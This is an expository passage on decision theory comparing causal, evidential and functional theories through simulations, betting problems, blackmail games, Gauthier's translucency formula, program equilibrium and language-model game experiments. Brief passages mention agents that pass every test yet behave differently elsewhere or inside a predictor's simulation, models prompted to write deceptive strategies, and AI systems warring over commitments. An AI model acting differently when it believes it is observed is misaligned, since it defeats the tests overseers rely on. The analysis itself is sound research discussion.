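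A game tree would remove the vagueness, since its payoffs depend only on chance and the player's moves, not on which theory she follows. The case of the copy would also stop being a problem, because the copy's move would count as another move by whoever is playing, and everyone who doesn't randomise would lose. But the strategy with the highest expected payoff from the root wins in every such tree by definition. Someone who thinks the player should judge each move from her position in the tree when she makes it has no reason to accept this as the right test.

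Oesterheld and Conitzer think it is unrealistic to expect a theory to earn the most in all circumstances, because for any theory one can invent a problem that rewards people for using a different one. They also point out that CDT and EDT define "expectation" differently. A neutral measure is hard to find because a comparison of actual winnings depends on which problems people face and how they came to face them, while a comparison of expected winnings requires a theory of expectation.

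### A simulated population

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) hoped to settle the question by experiment. He programmed populations of agents that play a game and earn utility. In each generation, 1% of the agents reproduce and 1% die, with high earners more likely to reproduce and low earners more likely to die. Another 0.1% change to a random type.

His first game is a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 7 units if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. The 10,000 agents start out split equally among CDT agents, who always defect; Cooperators, who always cooperate; and FDT agents. Before each game, each player receives a signal of the other's type, which is right 90% of the time. An FDT agent who receives the signal "FDT" reasons that an opponent of the same type with the same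 signal will do whatever she does, so she cooperates. If she receives any other signal, she defects.

In the first generation, the average payoffs per game are 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for CDT agents and 3.1 for Cooperators. FDT agents do best because they cooperate with each other and exploit the Cooperators. When the signal is right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defect and spread no faster than CDT agents. They begin to take over when the signal is right about 65% of the time.

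The most important assumption is that the signal reveals an agent's theory and not what she will do. A Cooperator's certainty to cooperate doesn't lead others to cooperate with her, and a CDT agent couldn't earn cooperation however she behaved. By Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, this is close to an unfair problem, since players treat each other according to the theory they follow. Topper also left out EDT, which he considered flawed and unpopular. EDT agents could use the same reasoning about opponents of their own type in this game, so the result favours agents who account for the correlation, whether or not they judge policies.

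Topper reports that FDT can also take over when CDT agents make up about nine tenths of the population at the start. At first the FDT agents are too rare to trust a signal that reads "FDT", so they defect like everyone else and have no advantage. They start to cooperate only when the two groups are about equal in size. Random mutation brings them to that point, and when Topper switched it off, the proportions stayed at about nine to one.

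His second game bears more directly on acts and policies. Each of 3,000 agents, half CDT and half FDT, faces two open boxes 100 times per generation. The small reward is 1,000, the large one is 10,000, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. FDT agents can expect 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910 per round, while CDT agents can expect 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100. The FDT agents quickly take over, even if the population starts out entirely CDT. When the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy are random, FDT agents quickly dominate in three runs out of six, with accuracy as low as 68.9% in one of the three. At that accuracy, taking one box yields more on average if the small reward is less than about 55% of the large one.

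These results confirm the arithmetic in the last row of the table, which critics of FDT don't dispute. Each agent has her theory before the predictor studies her, and natural selection acts on her winnings from every round, including those in which she finds the large box empty. If it acted only on winnings from the rounds in which that box was full, CDT agents would earn 11,000 to the FDT agents' 10,000 and would take over instead.

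In the third game, everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and tries to match two thirds of the average. A third of the players guess at random. In the first round, the CDT agents guess 23.68 and the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right. But Topper had the CDT agents ignore one another when they estimated the average, a simplification that he acknowledges and that causal reasoning doesn't require. If they had also predicted one another's guesses, both groups would have correctly guessed 20.

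### Whether an agent would keep its own theory

Another possible standard, which avoids comparing winnings, is whether people who follow a theory should, according to that theory, keep following it. CDT fails this test. Suppose that a predictor will scan an agent's brain on Friday and present her with Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On Thursday she can still influence the scan. If she turns herself into someone who takes one box, she causes the predictor to expect it, and her average winnings rise from $11,000 to $990,000. Under CDT she should make this change even if it costs her almost $979,000. On Friday night, after the scan, the same change could only lose her $1,000, so under CDT she should leave herself as she is.

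Commenters on Shlegeris's *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* (2019) call the result of such a rewrite "son-of-CDT". Her new self takes one box if the scan took place after the rewrite and both if before. She also continues to defect against a twin copied from her before the rewrite, because changing herself won't change the twin. If someone copies her afterwards, she and the copy will both cooperate. FDT ignores this difference in timing. So Demski's claim that CDT would choose FDT for later problems is true only of problems in which the forecasting or copying hasn't happened yet.

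An EDT agent would rewrite herself too, but she can do it later. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that when both boxes are open, committing to take only one is good evidence, until she looks, that the box she takes is full. She should therefore be willing to commit even after the predictor has left, as long as she hasn't yet seen inside.

Yudkowsky and Soares believe FDT passes the test in fair problems. An FDT agent who has just received a blackmail letter wouldn't want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay, because she thinks being someone who would switch makes blackmail more likely. But the test isn't neutral, since an agent has to judge the alternatives by the standard of the theory she already follows. It is also easy to pass, since even a bad theory would pass if it included an instruction never to abandon it.

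One participant in the discussion calls son-of-CDT the worst of both worlds, because it earns less than FDT and still sometimes requires acts that make things worse. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that it earns less only by a measure of utility that CDT rejects. By the causal measure, son-of-CDT is by definition the best procedure to adopt. He thinks the argument from self-modification needs a further premise, which he calls "No Self-Effacement": if a standard of rationality makes it rational to commit to a procedure, then every decision the procedure produces is rational. Anyone who judges acts and dispositions separately will reject this premise.

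### Two principles that conflict

Garfinkel states two principles. The first, "Don't Make Things Worse", is that it isn't rational to take a decision that would definitely make things worse. The second is "Don't Commit to a Policy That In the Future Will Sometimes Make Things Worse".

Both principles sound reasonable, but an agent can't always follow both. Suppose she will face the two open boxes tomorrow, and the predictor never errs and hasn't yet studied her. She can commit today to taking only the second box if it is full. If she commits, she will get $1,000,000. If she doesn't, she would take both boxes, so she will get $1,000. Declining the commitment would definitely make things worse, so the first principle forbids it. But if she keeps the commitment tomorrow, she will leave $1,000 behind when she could pick it up, and the second principle forbids that.

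Garfinkel finds the first principle very plausible and the second hardly plausible, so he gives up the second. He illustrates this with a version of Bomb in which the predictor puts a million dollars in a box if she expects you to open it, and a bomb if she doesn't. He thinks it could be rational to take a pill today that turns you into someone who would open the box whatever is in it. But he thinks that if you then saw a bomb in the box, opening it would be deeply irrational.

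Another participant doubted that the intuition is so precise. CDT seems attractive because it never recommends making things worse, yet it recommends becoming an agent who sometimes will. "A rational person would not do what definitely makes things worse" sounds as obvious as Garfinkel's first principle. People distinguish judging a person from judging a decision only after thinking about cases like Newcomb's problem. If so, the intuition may not favour the situation target as clearly as Garfinkel supposes. He replied that his own intuition really is about decisions.

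People who judge policies have to reject the second principle too, because an agent who follows the best policy will also commit to leaving the $1,000 behind. Unlike Garfinkel, they think the act the agent committed to is still rational when the time comes.

### A bet that loses money

Any decision theory does badly in some problem, so Oesterheld and Conitzer look for a problem in which an agent chooses to lose money when she could have walked away. Other people would also have a reason to set up such a problem.

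A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time, and he cannot choose at random. Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of holding the money, so he pays $1 for something worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average.

A buyer who follows CDT still buys. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities, before he chooses, that the seller predicted he would take box 1 or box 2. The boxes then hold money with probabilities 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂, which add up to at least 1 because p₁ + p₂ can't exceed 1. So at least one box has a probability of a half or more of holding money. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, and he expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying it. Once he has paid, he takes his choice into account and agrees with the seller that the box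 is probably empty.

A causal reasoner could object that the loss is only an expected one and that he calculates expectations differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to call off the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and he expects, as an outsider would, to lose 25 cents on it. So he pays the 20 cents, a certain loss that he could have avoided by refusing both offers.

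People's plans often change for good reason. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent wants to commit to one box before the scan but wants both boxes afterwards, because by then she can no longer affect the contents. But the buyer's forecast is already in place on both Monday and Tuesday, and he changes his mind only because he treats his present choice differently from a future one.

The seller doesn't need to be very accurate. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer values at least one box at $1.05 or more, but the one he buys is worth only 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 on average. Tossing a coin she couldn't predict would help him, since picking at random from the original boxes would gain him 50 cents on average. But under CDT, tossing the coin is never strictly better than buying the box that looks best, so he could follow CDT and never toss it. The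 seller could also discourage him by emptying the boxes if she saw him reach for a coin.

An EDT agent keeps her money because she expects each box to hold only $0.75 if she buys it. She would also refuse to pay on Monday, because she knows that she won't buy anything on Tuesday. She reaches both answers by looking for the best act given what she knows when she chooses, so the bet counts against causal reasoning but not against judging an act in its situation.

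Judging policies doesn't automatically solve the buyer's problem either. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of CDT in which the buyer follows the plan he would have committed to on Monday. He refuses to pay the 20 cents, since doing nothing on both days is clearly better. But the forecast was made on Sunday, so on Monday buying a box still looks profitable, and he loses 25 cents on average. To avoid that by causal reasoning about policies, he would have to rank them from a point before Sunday's forecast, when his policy could still affect it.

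## How well others can read the agent

The seller in Oesterheld and Conitzer's bet makes money only because she can predict which box the buyer will choose. The case for judging policies also relies on prediction, because paying the driver in the desert is the better policy only if the driver can tell who would pay. That case therefore depends on how much other people's behavior varies with what the agent would do, and on what happens when those people have policies of their own.

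### Binding oneself first

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling describes a kidnapper who has lost his nerve. He wants to release his prisoner but fears that the man will go to the police. The prisoner promises to keep quiet, but both of them know that he will have no reason to do so once he is free. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something he could be blackmailed for. If he has nothing to confess, he could commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. Schelling also points out that the law gives companies a "right" to be sued, without which nobody would rely on their promises.

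Game theory explains why the bare promise fails. Take a blackmailer who has set up a program that will publish a secret unless the victim pays her:

```
Blackmailer
 |
 +-- no demand ........... victim $0,        blackmailer $0
 |
 +-- demand --> Victim
                 |
                 +-- pays ...... victim -$10,000,  blackmailer +$10,000
                 +-- refuses ... victim -$100,000, blackmailer -$5,000
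```

In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. This game has two. In one, she makes the demand and he pays. In the other, he would refuse, so she makes no demand, and his readiness to refuse does him no harm because he never has to act on it.

In 1965, Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, which game theorists call subgame perfection. The players' strategies must also form an equilibrium in every part of the game that starts at a later move, taken on its own. After a demand, paying costs the victim $10,000 and refusing costs him $100,000, so a plan to refuse fails the test, and only the equilibrium in which he pays passes. Under the situation target, a single agent must meet the same requirement.

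The result changes if the victim can make himself unable to pay before she decides, and she can see that he has done so. She will then leave him alone. Economists call a player who moves first and is observed a Stackelberg leader, and the player who responds a follower. Macé describes decision problems involving a perfect predictor in these terms. The decision-maker is the leader even though he acts later, because the predictor responds to his choice as if she had already observed it. But leading helps only if the follower can see the move. A victim who privately resolves to refuse, but looks like every other victim, will get as many demands as they do.

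### Predictors as players

Armstrong argues that anyone who acts on a forecast of what an agent would do is another player, and that we can always describe her response to the forecast as her best move by choosing suitable payoffs. He illustrates this by turning Bomb into a story about ransomware. In Bomb, a man must either pay $100 or take a box with a live bomb in it. In Armstrong's version, an extortionist can encrypt a company's data, which corresponds to planting the bomb. The company can pay $100 to get its data back, or refuse and suffer a large loss. If it refuses, the extortionist also loses, because she has wasted her effort and attracted the police. So she forecasts the company's response and attacks only if she expects payment.

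Armstrong says he has added only a cost to the extortionist, which gives her a reason to spare companies that would refuse. Once in a trillion trillion times she misjudges a company, which refuses and loses its data. He regards this loss as an acceptable result of a policy that protected the company in every other case, and notes that players in games often accept a loss in one branch to gain in others.

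The comparison makes the policy look less strange, since many people admire a company that never pays ransoms. But they admire it partly because a real company expects more extortionists, and refusing today may deter later attacks. The man in Bomb is the last person in the universe, so that reason doesn't apply to him. Calling the problem a game doesn't favour the policy either, because under subgame perfection the company should pay. Armstrong sees this as an old dispute about whether to honour a commitment that is no longer beneficial, and he doesn't think the word "rational" settles it. Macé adds that a predictor's behaviour may not fit any set of payoffs and beliefs, though he expects game-theoretic reasoning to remain useful if the predictor is at least roughly an agent.

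### When it pays to refuse blackmail

Suppose the blackmailer in the tree forecasts correctly with probability a, both for people who would pay and for people who would refuse, and that she threatens only those she expects to pay. The average losses are:

- pay: a × $10,000
- refuse: (1 − a) × $100,000

Refusing is the better policy if her accuracy is above 10/11, or about 91%. If she is right 95% of the time, refusers lose $5,000 on average and payers lose $9,500. If she is right 80% of the time, refusers lose $20,000 on average and payers lose $8,000. In general, refusing is better when her accuracy exceeds L/(L + D), where L is the loss from exposure and D is the sum she demands.

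But she may threaten someone even when she predicts he will refuse. A payment brings her $10,000 and a refusal costs her $5,000, so a demand is worth making whenever the chance of payment is above one third. Suppose her predictions are right 95% of the time. If half of all possible victims would pay, someone she expects to refuse has only a 5% chance of paying, so she doesn't threaten him. If 95% of them would pay, his chance of paying is 50%, so she does.

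| Share of people who would pay | Whom she threatens | Average loss for a payer | Average loss for a refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2.6% | nobody | $0 | $0 |
| 2.6% to 90.5% | those she expects to pay | $9,500 | $5,000 |
| above 90.5% | everyone | $10,000 | $100,000 |

In the last row, both targets recommend paying. Her accuracy hasn't changed, but her conduct no longer depends on what the victim would do. The same thing happens if a refusal costs her very little. At $50, for example, she would threaten everyone even if just one person in ten would pay. Someone who sends the same threatening email to a million addresses is in this position. So whether a refuser gains from his policy depends partly on how many other people refuse, which he can't control.

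This assumes that the program publishes the secret automatically. If the blackmailer had to publish it herself after a refusal, she would lose $5,000 and gain nothing. A blackmailer who judged each act in its situation would then keep quiet, and a victim who knew that could safely refuse, so the blackmailer needs a readable commitment as much as the victim does.

### Gauthier's formula for translucent people

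In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier works out how readable people must be for keeping agreements to benefit them. He compares straightforward maximizers, who always take the option that is best for them at the time, with constrained maximizers, who cooperate with people they take to be constrained too and otherwise behave like straightforward ones. He assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their disposition better than by guesswork but not with certainty.

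Exploiting someone who cooperates is worth 1, and being exploited is worth 0. If nobody cooperates, each person gets n, and if both do, each gets c, which is more. The other terms are:

- r, the share of constrained maximizers in the population
- p, the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate
- q, the chance that a constrained maximizer fails to recognize a straightforward one who has recognized her, and is exploited

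In this notation, the two dispositions are worth:

- constrained: n + r × p × (c − n) − (1 − r) × q × n
- straightforward: n + r × q × (1 − n)

The constrained disposition is therefore better if

p/q > (1 − n)/(c − n) + (1 − r)n / (r(c − n))

If n = 1/3, c = 2/3 and the population is evenly mixed (r = 1/2), the right-hand side is 2 + 1 = 3, so constrained maximizers must cooperate with each other more than three times as often as straightforward maximizers exploit them. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, the constrained disposition is worth 0.433 and the straightforward one 0.4. If p falls to 0.6 and q rises to 0.3, the figures are 0.383 and 0.433, so the straightforward disposition is better.

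Gauthier had argued in an earlier essay that constrained maximizers do better because only they have any chance of making and keeping an agreement. The formula shows that they do better only if their chance of cooperating outweighs the risk that others will take advantage of them.

### Forecasting what strangers will do

In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested how well people can read one another. Strangers met in groups of three and talked for up to half an hour, knowing they would then play a one-off prisoner's dilemma for money. They could promise to cooperate, but nobody could enforce a promise. Each person then went to a separate room, chose a move against each of the other two, and predicted their moves.

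Players cooperated 73.7% of the time. Of the 161 people forecast to cooperate, 130 did (80.7%), and of the 37 forecast to defect, 21 did (56.8%). Random forecasts would have been right about 74% of the time when they predicted cooperation and 26% when they predicted defection. In *We Can See Inside* (2016), Jason Sparks, Tyler Burleigh and Pat Barclay ran three further studies of this kind and reanalysed the known replications. They confirmed that people can forecast these choices better than chance after a short conversation.

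For the traveller, the more useful figures are how often partners expected cooperation from those who cooperated and from those who defected. They expected it from 130 of the 146 who cooperated (89%) and from 31 of the 52 who defected (60%). If the driver read travellers this well, and rescued those she expected to pay, paying would be the better policy as long as the reward cost less than about a third of what the lift was worth. Escape from the desert is easily worth more than three times the $1,000 reward, so the traveller would do better with a policy of paying.

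People as readable as these students would gain from being constrained maximizers only when cooperation is very valuable and exploiting others adds little. If each player's reading of the other is independent, p is about 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.79 and q is about 0.60 × 0.89 = 0.53, so p/q is about 1.5. With the payoffs above, the ratio has to exceed 2 even if nearly everyone else is a constrained maximizer. But if mutual cooperation is worth 0.9 and mutual defection 0.1, the ratio only has to exceed 1.25, even if only half the population are constrained maximizers.

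These are correlations, though, and someone choosing a policy needs to know whether changing it would change how others read him. A naturally warm person may look trustworthy whatever he intends to do. The experiment doesn't distinguish people who gave away their intentions from people whose manner happened to correlate with cooperation.

### Programs that read each other

In Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a computer program, which receives the code of the other player's program as input and then chooses a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

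The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs from the twin prisoner's dilemma, two players who submit CliqueBot get $1,000,000 each. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most $1,000. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the code must match to the last byte, so an extra blank line would end cooperation between two programs that behave identically.

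Mihály Bárász and colleagues removed this weakness in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. It might seem that two FairBots would wait for each other forever, but they cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. According to the theorem, if a proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. The argument runs:

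1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If S had a proof, each FairBot would find it, and so each would cooperate, making S true.
3. The proof system can establish step 2 for itself, so it can prove that S is true if S is provable.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S.
5. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

An opponent that defects can't exploit FairBot, because a sound proof system can't prove that the opponent will cooperate. Programs can also simulate each other instead of looking for proofs. *Math for AI safety* describes programs that run the opponent's code and respond to the result, but sometimes act without simulating so that the nested simulations end.

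In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) gave eight programs full access to each other's code and let the more successful ones spread. One of the eight was a version of FairBot with a limit on the length of proofs. Every population they simulated ended up cooperating fully. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

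The outcome also depends on which move requires a proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect meets their version of FairBot, it cooperates and FairBot defects, even though the two programs sound similar. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program turns it into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

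They also prove that partial readability doesn't help if each player can always make her program play any move without changing what the other program observes about it. The game then has the same equilibrium outcomes (leaving aside random strategies) as it would if nobody could read anything. Testing an agent from outside can fail to rule this out, because an agent that behaves well on every test input may behave differently on others. Armstrong makes a similar point about Newcomb's problem. An agent that could tell whether it was in the predictor's simulation would take one box there and both boxes in reality.

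None of these results assumes FDT. The players choose which program to submit, and the other program reads it afterwards, so a causal reasoner has an ordinary reason to submit FairBot. The results support judging the policy in the sense that conditional policies do well when others can read them. They don't show that a traveller already in town should pay, because FairBot can never reconsider after its opponent has moved.

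### Language models in such games

Reading arbitrary code is hard in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's code, the top three ignored it and played at random. Language models are better at it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models could read each of 239 programs and predict if it would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or class names, and 84% when every name was replaced with a meaningless string.

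A model then wrote programs for repeated games against itself, with instructions to be cooperative, to be deceptive or simply to maximize its score. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the pure score-maximizers took over. Although code was open to inspection, the programs relied on reading it mainly in the first round. After that, the model mostly adapted to what its opponent had done before.

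In Glass, each player writes a strategy in plain English instead of code. A language model reads both documents, and one player then decides whether to share 60 units equally with the other or keep them all. Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it, scored highest of the nine strategies. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. With Glass's payoffs, one share received makes up for about five given away, so players gave up little by sharing to earn goodwill.

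Glass concludes that this setting rewards functional rather than causal decision theory, because a causal reasoner deciding each round separately would always take. But the authors choose a whole document that others will read, so a causal reasoner has the same reason to write a conditional document as to submit FairBot. Glass also finds that conditional sharing is best for altruistic authors whether they choose individually or treat their choices as linked, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on functional decision theory.

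*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) told nine models how similar they were to their opponent in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, but gave them no policy to read. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching completely somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Players got 2 each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected; if only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other got 0. With these payoffs, an evidential reasoner should cooperate if she thinks the other player's choice would follow hers more than half the time.

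This shows how the models reason, not which reasoning is correct. Some models cooperated just as readily when Kundu and colleagues told them that the similarity score came from rolling dice or tossing coins, which can't predict how an opponent will behave. An agent that cooperates because someone tells it that its opponent thinks the same way is easy to deceive.

### The costs of a fixed policy

An opponent can be hard to handle because it can't read the agent at all. Suppose two players each ask for a whole number of dollars, and each gets what she asked for if the requests total no more than $10. Otherwise both get nothing. One player is a machine that always asks for $9. Someone who judges her act in its situation asks for $1, the most she can get, while someone whose policy is never to accept less than half gets nothing, and her refusal doesn't change what the machine asks for. But if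 people can choose which machine to send, and they know that their opponent will settle for $1, they will send this one. Refusing less than half is therefore the more profitable policy only if the people choosing the machine respond to it.

When opponents respond to an agent's commitments, the agent can gain by committing first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other then has to swerve. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences will race to commit first, since each can exploit an opponent who gives in to commitments already made. The clock time of a commitment matters less than what each agent knows about the other when it commits.

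Both drivers may commit to going straight by throwing out their steering wheels before either sees what the other has done. Suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves wins $1,000, and the one who swerves loses $1,000. If both swerve, neither wins or loses anything, and if they crash, each loses $100,000. If x is the chance that the other driver has already committed unseen, the expected value of committing is (1 − x) × $1,000 − x × $100,000, and the expected value of waiting is −x × $1,000. Committing is better only if x is below 1%. But the other driver can also win $1,000 by committing first, and so has the same reason to hurry.

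The commitment race matters for updateless agents because, as Kokotajlo points out, becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. An agent that becomes updateless early makes them knowing little about whom it will meet. He recalls resolving to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and is now glad he couldn't bind himself.

Even agents who commit only to resisting bullying can end up in a fight, because they may define bullying differently. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that go to war because their standards of fair division differ slightly. Or suppose two sisters must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing, and the younger has no use for more than $50. One standard, named after John Nash, maximizes the product of their gains and gives each $50. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each the same fraction of the most she could have got, which is $66.67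 for the elder and $33.33 for the younger. If each has committed to the standard that favours her, they get nothing, because their claims total $116.67 and each sees the other as greedy.

Glass's tournament produced a similar conflict. One strategy takes from anyone who shares unconditionally, because this generosity rewards exploiters. Another protects generous players by taking from anyone who would take from them. Both share with ordinary cooperators and punish exploiters, but they also punish each other. In the populations he simulated, total welfare was almost the same whichever of the two survived.

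### Proposed remedies

Yudkowsky has suggested refusing an unfair demand with a probability just high enough that the person making it gains nothing by it. If the younger sister thinks $50 is fair and the elder asks for $66.67, the younger can accept slightly less than three quarters of the time. The elder then averages a little under $50, which is no better than asking for $50, and they still usually reach an agreement. But sometimes they get nothing, even though both meant well.

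Another proposal imposes a waiting period before any commitment becomes binding, so that each party can see what the others do and then confirm or withdraw. This prevents two drivers in a game of chicken from both throwing out their steering wheels without seeing the other do it. But it works only if everyone accepts the rule, and the parties may then compete to confirm last. An agent could also adopt a policy that gives the other side its best result when that side visibly does its part in a good joint plan. The other side then has a reason to be readable and to cooperate, provided the two agree on what a good plan is.

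*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) argued that an agent could escape the race by refusing to think about the other side until it had committed itself. Its author soon reported a possibly fatal flaw, and now hopes only that the method can stop a small overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

Tobias Baumann proposed "surrogate goals" as a way to make failed threats harmless. An agent comes to care about something worthless, such as a particular token, as much as it cares about what it really values. A blackmailer can then threaten the token instead, just as effectively, and nobody suffers if she carries out the threat. This works only if she can see that the agent would give in to save the token.

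People who keep to the situation target can change the game instead, as Schelling's prisoner does when he gives the kidnapper a hold over him. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in four social dilemmas and found that recent models always defected in a single round with no further arrangements. It then added repeated play, reputations, mediators who act for the players, or contracts that attach payments to actions. The paper proves that each arrangement can support better outcomes for everyone in a subgame perfect equilibrium, so the players can cooperate without ever taking a step that is worse for them at the time. In the experiments, contracts and mediators worked best, and repeated play was much less effective when partners kept changing.
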